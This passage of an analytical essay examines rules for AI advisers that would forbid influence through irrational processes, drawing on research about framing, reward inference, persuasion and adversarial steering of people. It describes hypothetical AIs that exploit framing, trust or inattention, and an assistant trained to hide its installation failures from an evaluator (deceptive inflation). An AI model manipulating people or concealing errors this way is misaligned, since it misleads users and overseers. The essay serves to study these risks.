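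The inference can be quite strong. Consider a patient who thinks it equally likely that a survival rate of 90 per cent is better or worse than the alternatives offer. To put illustrative numbers on surgeons' habits, let them mention survival 80 per cent of the time when the rate is better and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. After hearing about survival, her probability that the rate is better should be

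0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

After the patient hears about deaths, the probability should be 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. A patient who ignored the wording would discard information.

Experiments confirm that speakers give such clues and that listeners use them. McKenzie and colleagues describe one in which participants read about either an impressive or an unimpressive research team and then reported its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successful projects, rather than failures, if the team was impressive. In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to put "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. They tended to choose the cup that had been full, even though both now held the same amount.

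Leong and co-authors, whose work McKenzie and colleagues review, tested whether inferences of this kind are enough to produce a framing effect. They told people either that a basketball player had made 40 per cent of his shots or that he had missed 60 per cent. People valued him more highly when they read about the shots he made. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how often a typical player scores, and those who read about shots made tended to give lower estimates. A third group saw both of the player's percentages and one of these estimates. They valued him more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, so the inference about typical players was enough to produce the effect, even without framing the player's record.

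People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical. The same people responded to the framing of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else, which suggests that they were protected by their knowledge of basketball rather than by a general resistance to framing.

This explanation doesn't cover every framing effect. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another version describes the same options in terms of deaths. In a recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 71 per cent of those who passed a comprehension question chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, compared with 55 per cent when they read about deaths. Within each version, both options are framed the same way, so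 it is unclear how the frame could signal that one is better, and McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established that it does. A single label for framing would therefore group a response that often tracks information with one that may not.

Asking people which responses are sensible gives no clear answer either. In another experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to let a doctor's wording influence her, and reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. McKenzie and colleagues defend the information account, and they note that other researchers who used a different approach got rather different results.

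### Nudges as reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy extends this argument from framing to nudges in general. He thinks that most nudges work by giving people reasons, often by implying a recommendation, although both supporters and opponents usually assume that nudges bypass reasoning. For example, if an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object, the staff may reasonably infer that someone competent thinks the plan suitable.

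Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists decided whether a patient needed a CT scan. When the decision was theirs alone, 54 per cent ordered one. When they learned that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational attachment to the status quo, because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's judgement is also evidence about what the patient needs.

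Levy's argument is harder to accept for ballot papers. Candidates listed first gain a small advantage even where officials draw the order by lot and it therefore carries no information about quality. Levy suggests that voters take a high position as a recommendation, and that a mechanism designed to respond to recommendations is misfiring. He still counts it as a reasoning mechanism because that is its function.

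This standard is too generous for the channel rule, because a mechanism with the right function can still respond to something irrelevant. If a designer labelled processes by their function, an AI could put its favoured candidate first in every list it showed to voters. Levy himself says that a designer can undermine people's autonomy by presenting them with bad reasons, just as a liar can. But if the label depends on whether the reasons are good, the designer has to judge the message and its setting as well as the process.

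### Exploiting the inference

Now suppose an AI that earns a point for every operation replaces the patient's surgeon. The designer has read the research on information leakage and labels the patient's inference from wording as rational. The AI tells every patient "90 per cent survive", however good the alternatives are. If the patient assumes that it chooses its words as surgeons do, her probability that the rate is better than the alternatives still rises from 0.5 to 0.67. It should have stayed at 0.5, because an AI that always uses the same frame reveals nothing about how the rate compares with the alternatives. The designer's label corrects a model that wrongly forbade influence through this inference, but it also wrongly permits the AI to mislead patients through it.

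Other patients would also learn less from an honest surgeon's choice of words if half of all speakers behaved like this AI and patients could not tell which. The correct probability after hearing about survival would then be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56.

People can partly defend themselves against framing. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 participants and varied whether the speaker was cooperating or competing with the listener. Framing effects were consistently smaller when the two were competing, but only occasionally smaller when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. Listeners thus seem to notice a conflict of interest more readily than other signs that a frame is uninformative. An adviser that presents itself as the customer's helper hides the clue that would make her wary.

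Skill at understanding language doesn't protect people, and it may make them more vulnerable. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which literally means that the two groups are equal but presents boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults read a report containing either sentences of this kind or the same sentences with the groups reversed, and then chose which group was naturally better at mathematics. Most participants later cited one of these sentences as an influence on their answer. Among those who did not cite one, 77 per cent chose boys when boys were the standard, compared with 35 per cent when girls were. Among those who cited one, the figures were 51 and 29 per cent.

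Holmes and colleagues also tested how well participants could detect this implication in sentences about invented groups. People whose answers followed the framing scored 80 per cent on average, and the others scored 70 per cent. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the framing works through an ability people need to understand one another. An AI could use the same ability to convey a stereotype through sentences that are literally true.

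Some defenders of nudging would say that a surgeon cannot avoid framing, since even if he gives both figures, he must say one first. If the channel rule forbade all influence through framing, it would then prohibit every way of stating the risk, and he could not follow it strictly. But that doesn't excuse choosing the frame most likely to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this excuse to that of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors and says that some bumping was inevitable.

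Klenk would distinguish the surgeon from the AI by why each chose the words. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. The surgeon who mentions survival because the rate is unusually good passes this test, while the AI that mentions it to get more patients to agree to surgery fails. But the patient makes the same inference in both cases, so no label on her inference could distinguish the two.

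A designer could also require the adviser to state the comparison that its wording would otherwise imply, such as that 90 per cent of patients survive this operation and 95 per cent survive the usual one. The basketball experiment suggests that people who know what is typical rely much less on the frame. Like the remedies for selected evidence, this requirement applies to the content of messages.

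### Choices without a settled preference

All this assumes that the patient has a settled preference, which the frame informs or distorts. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people often have none. A shopper may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which she would stop wanting it. At $15 she has no reason to prefer the hat to the money or the money to the hat. If one description leads her to buy and another leads her to refuse, neither choice is a mistake.

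An AI seller could still profit from framing that seems harmless. If it describes each hat in a way that makes her willing to pay $19, it will earn $80 more from ten hats than a seller who charges $11. No single purchase goes against her values, so a partition that forbids only processes leading to mistakes would permit all ten. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that individually unobjectionable choices can sometimes cause trouble in combination.

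Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that never overrules what people choose. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim explains elsewhere that the approach defines welfare directly by choice, so the economist does not need to know what people are really trying to achieve.

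The standard ranks the cheaper of the two index funds, which differ only in their charges, above the expensive one if the saver never buys the expensive one when the cheap one is on offer. Its weakness is that it often cannot rank the options. If she chooses shares under one description and cash under another, neither is unambiguously chosen. If she bought the expensive fund even once on the adviser's recommendation, the standard would no longer rank the cheap one above it.

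Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements that exclude some choices as mistakes. If an economist excludes every purchase that followed a recommendation, the cheap fund is again unambiguously better. But the economist can exclude those purchases only after deciding that the saver's deference is an error, which is the question the designer needed to answer.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the wider practice of working out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there may be no such agent. An economist who removed the saver's fear, habits and sensitivity to wording might find that she had no remaining preference between shares and cash.

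*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends *preference purification*. It argues that economists can do without an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. For example, if the saver says that only her income at 67 matters to her and then rejects a fund because she dislikes its logo, her attitudes conflict. An adviser could point this out without claiming to know what a perfectly rational version of her would want.

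That is a reasonable defence when a person has firm commitments. It helps less when two of her attitudes conflict and she hasn't decided which matters more, because consistency requires her to give up one of them but doesn't determine which. This objection is less serious for the channel rule than for a rule that requires an AI to satisfy purified preferences, since the channel rule leaves the final choice to her. But its designer still has to decide which of her responses track her reasons, and her reasons may not settle that.

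### What over-forbidding costs

The saver's shares fall by 20 per cent in a week, and she wants to sell everything that night. The adviser could tell her that many people feel frightened at such times and that she can wait until morning to decide. This would comfort her and might prevent a choice she would regret. But the channel rule forbids the message, even if the designer has correctly labelled panic as a bias, because it would change her chance of selling by calming her panic. The rule allows no effect through a forbidden process, whether the message strengthens that process or weakens it.

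A designer could amend the rule to allow messages that weaken a bias. The AI would then have to estimate what the saver would do without her panic, so that it could tell calming her from making her complacent. In this case, the AI could instead let her decide the next day, when the panic has passed. A lasting fear of poverty would not pass overnight, so the AI would need the estimate, which would require the kind of purified preference that Infante and colleagues doubt exists.

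The rule also makes no allowance for people who want to be pushed. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly accept persuasion from services that help them lose weight or learn a skill. A woman might ask a fitness app to nag her every morning until she goes for a run. Nagging can influence her regardless of her reasons, so a designer would probably forbid it, even though she has good reason to ask for it. El-Sayed and colleagues find the line between rational persuasion and manipulation hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a coach who presents sound evidence about the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about her body.

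Forbidding a useful process can also increase manipulation. Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever a smoker joins a programme to help people quit. A photograph of a diseased lung would frighten smokers about as much as the risk warrants and raise the chance of joining by 0.12. Showing only the three most favourable of ten studies on the programme would raise it by 0.08, and showing all ten by 0.04. The designer has forbidden fear and permitted updating on evidence, with no separate label for smokers ignoring how the evidence was chosen. The assistant would therefore show the three studies instead of the photograph.

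Forbidding fear makes the assistant send the three selected studies instead of the photograph. The number of extra smokers who join falls from 120 to 80 in every 1,000, and those 80 join with an exaggerated idea of how well the programme works. The loophole in the label for evidence existed before the ban, but the assistant had no reason to use it while it could send the honest warning.

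## How optimisation enlarges errors in a human model

A designer who finds wrong labels of both kinds will probably try to improve her human model, hoping that a nearly correct model will do almost no harm. How much harm it does depends on how the model's errors affect what the AI infers about people, and on what happens when the AI searches for the messages that the model rates as most effective.

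### How a small error affects the inferred reward

One way to label a customer's responses is to compare them with her inferred wants, counting a response as rational if it serves those wants and as a bias if it defeats them. The labels are then only as accurate as the inference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate too. They assumed that the correct human model would lead to a single correct reward function, setting aside the problem that any reward function can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner.

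In Hong and colleagues' set-up, a list of numbers θ describes what a person wants. The modeller chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under her human model. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the model underestimates the probability of actions the person takes.

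Hong and colleagues prove a negative result for people who choose from a continuous range, such as any percentage from 0 to 100. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the modelling error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model's error stays within that limit in every situation, and whose most probable actions are exactly the observed ones. Yet the modeller gets that person's wants, represented by θ, badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

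Suppose the bank asks customers what percentage of their savings they want in shares. In its model, cautious customers name low figures and bold ones name high figures. This is true, except that one cautious customer in 10,000 names a figure in a band near 90 per cent that is a millionth of the scale wide. Two bold customers in a million also name a figure in that band. The model's predictions are nearly perfect, but if the bank has observed only one customer and her figure falls in the band, the model will classify her as bold. If the two types are equally common, she is actually 50 times as likely to be cautious as bold.

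Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. Their proof places the person's quirk at exactly the actions the modeller happened to observe, and the person would hardly ever take a slightly different action. A representative sample from cautious customers would contain mostly low figures.

Their positive result rules out these quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. An action can therefore become more likely and then less likely as θ increases, but it cannot become less likely and then more likely again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

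expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence over the situations the person visits.

If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

Many choices plausibly satisfy the assumption. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because she comes to like chocolate even more. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when θ is between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the assumption fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

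The bound can also be too loose to be useful. One of their formulas gives an upper limit on the divergence when a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. Their small grid problems have five actions, a highest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's own discount factor is 0.97, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 500. For comparison, a model that guesses at random among five actions has a divergence of about 1.6 from a person who always takes the same one.

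The experiments are more reassuring than the formulas. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them, then tried human models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. As the model came closer to the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake. However, the unknown reward was a single number that the researchers already knew, and nobody could check the saver's wish for security in the same way.

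### Why an average over ordinary behaviour gives little comfort

The positive result averages the model's error over the situations that people reach by their own choices, but an AI adviser can change which situations they face. Suppose the bank's model has a divergence of 0.001 in 99.9 per cent of the situations a customer normally meets, and a divergence of 2 in the rest, such as an evening with six urgent messages about her savings. The average is then about 0.003. If the adviser finds that such evenings increase sales and creates them almost all the time, the average rises to nearly 2, more than 600 times as much.

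The bank's inferences from her ordinary behaviour remain as accurate as before. But if it keeps learning from her behaviour during those evenings, the upper limit on its error rises with the average divergence. It might conclude from her panicked purchases that she enjoys urgent offers, much as the AI in the heroin model concluded that the man wanted the drug.

A small error in the inferred reward can lead to a large error in what the AI does. Suppose each message from the adviser annoys a customer as much as losing half a penny would, but the human model rates it as pleasing her as much as gaining half a penny. An adviser that can send one message a week will do little damage. If it can send 10,000, it will send them all, calculating that she is £50 better off when she is £50 worse off. Hong and colleagues bound only the error in the reward, because some environments amplify small disagreements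 between the inferred and true rewards, and no bound on the AI's performance is possible without knowing the environment.

The guarantee would hold if the designer knew that her model was accurate in every situation the adviser could create. To know this, she would have to observe customers in situations that have never occurred, and she could create many of them only by sending the kinds of messages the channel rule is meant to prevent.

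### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Hong and colleagues' reassuring result applies to models that are already close to the truth. The standard assumption of Boltzmann rationality may not be that close, since it treats systematic biases as random errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much this assumption worsens reward inference by simulating people who were short-sighted, were overoptimistic or overestimated their control over chance events. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's.

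Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. Suppose the bank initially thinks a customer is equally likely to want a good retirement income or to want to spend her money now. She is so short-sighted that she spends it in either case. In the model, each choice to spend is three times as likely if she really wants to spend. After five such choices, the modelled probability that she wants a retirement income falls to 1/(1 + 3⁵), or 0.4 per cent, when it should still be 50 per cent.

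Chan and colleagues found that modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength often still led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness. This should help a designer, because it is easier to establish that people tend to put things off than to measure how much each customer does. But she must already have classified the behaviour as a bias, and each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

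A bias can reveal what someone wants, if the human model represents the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. An observer needed 1.386 units of information to identify a driver's preferences. Watching the far-sighted drivers provided 0.004 units, and watching the most short-sighted provided 0.696. So an adviser with a good model of the saver's weaknesses might understand better what she wants, but it would also know more about how to influence her.

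### What people never noticed

A model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. If a robot's model assumes she compared the two, the robot will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

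Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she values the cheap packet at 2 more than the flashy one or at 2 less, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. After she buys the flashy packet once, the robot is 88 per cent sure that she prefers it. After three such purchases, it is 99.8 per cent sure. But she saw only one packet each time, so her purchases were no evidence of which she prefers.

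If the human model wrongly includes a taste for flashy packaging, it will classify a shopper's response to such packaging as rational, because choosing it appears to serve her wants. The channel rule then allows a shop's AI to use packaging to sell her anything. Each time the AI makes a product conspicuous, she is more likely to buy it, and the model counts the purchase as further evidence of the taste.

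Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind cancel out on average when the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to assume too few options as too many. In their experiments, the worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed the person could choose the best option, and she also had options missing from the robot's model. In the extreme case, her choice is, by her true preferences, the worst of the options the robot assumes she has, so the robot infers that she wants the opposite of what she does.

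A designer might therefore prefer a model that makes less harmful kinds of error, as Freedman and colleagues suggest. But errors cancel out only if nothing selects for them. An AI that profits from the shopper's inattention will seek out products whose alternatives she overlooks, and those are the cases in which the model is wrong about her.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

In the peanut example, the model is wrong about what the shopper saw. The same mistake can occur when people train an AI by rating its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI has done, such as a person reading a short log of a long computing task. The evaluator infers what probably happened and rates the work by how good she expects it to be. Standard training treats her rating as if she had seen everything, so it teaches the AI to maximise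 how good its work looks to her rather than how good it is.

Lang and colleagues call one result deceptive inflation. An AI's behaviour meets their definition if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best behaviour would, and also makes her overestimate the AI's work by more on average. The definition does not depend on intentions.

In the main example, an assistant installs a driver and then tries to install a second piece of software. It can run the second installation normally, in which case the log shows any error, or it can suppress error messages. A suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. To add some numbers, suppose the driver is worth 1 point, a successful second installation adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden one subtracts 10. The second installation succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When a log shows only the driver, the evaluator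 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has hidden a failure.

She then values such a log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 10) = 0. She values an open failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure looks better than admitting it.

| Behaviour | Average value as it appears to the evaluator | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−4) = 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.8 | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−9) = 7.0 |

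Training would therefore teach the assistant to hide its errors. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the evaluator puts the probability of hidden failure below 50 per cent.

Her reasoning has no obvious bias. If most assistants stop after installing the driver, a short log is weak evidence of a hidden failure. It becomes conclusive only once the assistant has learned to always attempt the second installation and hide the result. A designer who tested her reading of logs beforehand would probably label it rational, and the channel rule would then permit the assistant to exploit it. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would give ratings that were right on average, but real evaluators seldom know exactly how the assistant behaves.

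Making the evaluator more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In another example, an assistant can install a package silently or fill the log with details that the evaluator would rather not read. If she too readily assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the details. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means doing worse work to look less bad. They prove that when each state of the world always produces the same observation, any behaviour that looks best to the evaluator without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best behaviour that does not look best.

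Another remedy is to give the training system information about what the evaluator can see and what she believes. In four small experiments where standard training produced the wrong behaviour, this correction produced the right one in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so her ratings contain too little information to infer whether she minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings do contain enough information, sufficiently small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred value of the AI's work.

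This resembles Hong and colleagues' positive result and has a similar limitation. The proof takes the evaluator's beliefs as given and assumes that what she observes depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues leave out AI systems that tell people directly how well things are going, such as one that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. The bank's adviser talks to the saver all day, so it can change the beliefs that must be known for the correction to work.

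### An adversary trained on a model of people

These results rest mostly on mathematics and simulated people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether an AI that learns to exploit a model of human choice can also exploit real people. They first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer the network's choices towards a chosen goal, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

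| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's target 70 per cent of the time, against an even split of 50 |
| Pressing a key, except at rare signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the signals came at random |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 with a greedy adversary, 155 with a fair one | The greedy one earned more than a partner who repaid at random, and the fair one left a smaller gap in earnings |

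In the task with two squares, each choice either earned a small reward or did not. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and could not change an assignment after seeing the choice. It began by rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once a person had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one, where they would go uncollected. If the person chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

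The process behind this result would count as rational under almost any partition, because people were learning from experience and every reward they saw was real. Suppose a participant has chosen the target 40 times and received 14 rewards, and has chosen the other square 10 times and received one. If each square gives rewards at a steady rate, 35 per cent against 10 per cent is a good reason to prefer the target. Her mistake is to assume that the rates are steady, though that assumption is usually sensible when nobody is arranging the results.

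In the investment task, the greedy adversary exploited trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. The greedy adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Relying on a partner who has repaid you is a reasonable response to evidence, so a designer would probably permit influence through trust. The fair adversary also built trust with high early repayments when people invested little, but used it to even out the two players' earnings, so a rule that only labels trust as rational or irrational would not distinguish between the two adversaries.

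The key-pressing task was the only one in which the adversary relied mainly on something a designer would readily call a weakness. People had to press a key on 90 per cent of trials and hold back on the rest, and the habit of pressing grew harder to resist as the task went on. The adversary put more of the signals to hold back towards the end, without any information about how the individual was responding.

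Dezfouli and colleagues did not give their adversaries a channel rule. With these labels, the rule would have stopped only the adversary that relied on lapses of attention and left the other two largely unaffected. The stakes were low, since participants earned 40 cents plus a cent for each reward or unit of money. People might be more careful with larger sums, such as their pensions. They might also be easier to influence in conversation, where an adviser has far more options than deciding which square to reward.

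Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks as their models, with ten units for the squares and three for the investment task. Useful manipulation therefore doesn't require a detailed account of how people think, as long as the model is of the right kind of learner. An adversary trained against a simple textbook learning rule steered that rule to the target 73 per cent of the time, but succeeded only 58 per cent of the time against the network trained on people.

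The more recent paper *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a method for auditing whether a system is using rewards to steer its users covertly. The method is based on similarly small networks, with four units. Such an audit could expose steering that no individual user would notice. A bank would still have to decide which steering to forbid, since the fair adversary steered people too.

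### When the model mispredicts people

Errors in its model can also make an optimiser less effective. In the task with the squares, the adversary reached 76.4 per cent against the network but only 70 per cent against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose choices trained the network. They also point out that an adversary may push people into situations unlike any in the training data, where the network's predictions are poor. An adversary that picks the tactics the network rates most highly will pick some that the network overrates.

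Language models used as stand-ins for people seem to have a similar fault. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a study in which language models played a game designed for people. The player spends points to uncover the prizes in several baskets and then picks a basket. The researchers varied whether the game presented one basket as the default, suggested it or highlighted it. According to the headline, misleading nudges affected the models far more than they affect people. A bank that tested its adviser's messages on simulated customers might therefore greatly overestimate how much a default or a highlighted option would influence real ones.

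*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that tiny changes to pictures, designed to fool image-recognition systems, also shift what people see in them, though far less. An adviser trained on simulated customers could similarly learn some tricks that fail on real customers and others that work on them, but less strongly.

The bank would soon discover which tricks fail, because sales would fall short of the forecast. Retraining on real sales would make the model's predictions more accurate and the adviser more persuasive, but it would not correct any wrong label on deference or trust.

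## What persuasion experiments show about a facts-and-arguments rule

The simplest partition permits influence through facts and arguments and forbids everything else, such as fear, guilt, flattery and social pressure. Under this rule, the bank's adviser could show the saver any number of figures but could not add a countdown timer. Several research groups have run relevant randomised trials, which assign people by chance to different kinds of chatbot. The results would support the rule if facts persuaded people mainly of true things and most of the danger came from the forbidden tactics.

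### Facts do most of the persuading

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

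Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.

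*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the same idea with a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot did much worse when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. When they dropped the instruction to persuade and let it supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.62 points out of 100, with no detectable difference from the standard chatbot. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in conversations about elections, models persuaded with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

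An honest adviser would therefore lose very little under a facts-and-arguments rule, but a dishonest one could still use the most effective method these researchers found.

### More claims, less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all conditions, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the model was told to use information.

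Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a system in which one model wrote at least 12 candidate replies for each turn of the conversation and another chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. In open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Nobody had asked the selecting model to favour falsehoods; it had learned only which replies change minds. Training the same open-source models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

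The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

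*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

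The advantage extended to donations. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking to an AI that gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves raised it by about 21 pence.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the difference between the AI and the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The average number of claims in each condition predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims.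 People hardly noticed when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Padding can persuade someone who reasons in this last way, so she is largely not responding to the reasons themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A partition that permits "facts and arguments" would permit all three kinds of influence.

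Long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, so the survey does not support the idea that it had persuaded people more superficially. But the comparison is not very informative, because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

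### Restricting a model to accurate claims

The closest test of the rule is a series of experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

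The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to lie. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade.

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Clearly false claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
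|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | 5.9% | 4.55 | 10.98 |

These results support the rule. Without the restriction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Adding the restriction, a single sentence in the instructions, reduced the model's ability to spread them by nearly two-thirds, without detectably reducing its ability to debunk them.

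Besides removing false claims, the restriction sometimes kept the model from promoting the theory. This happened in 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so, and in these the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's failure to comply. On these figures, that failure accounts for a little over half of the fall in the average from 11.9 to 4.55, and the rest came from conversations in which the model complied.

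The distinction matters because the model changed sides when the facts did not support the conclusion it had to defend. The model's judgement of the conclusion protected people, and dividing the listener's mental processes into rational and irrational ones does not provide that judgement. It would also help the bank's saver less. GPT-4o may correctly reject the claim that a government is controlling people with aircraft trails, but there is no comparable fact about whether she should accept more risk for a higher return.

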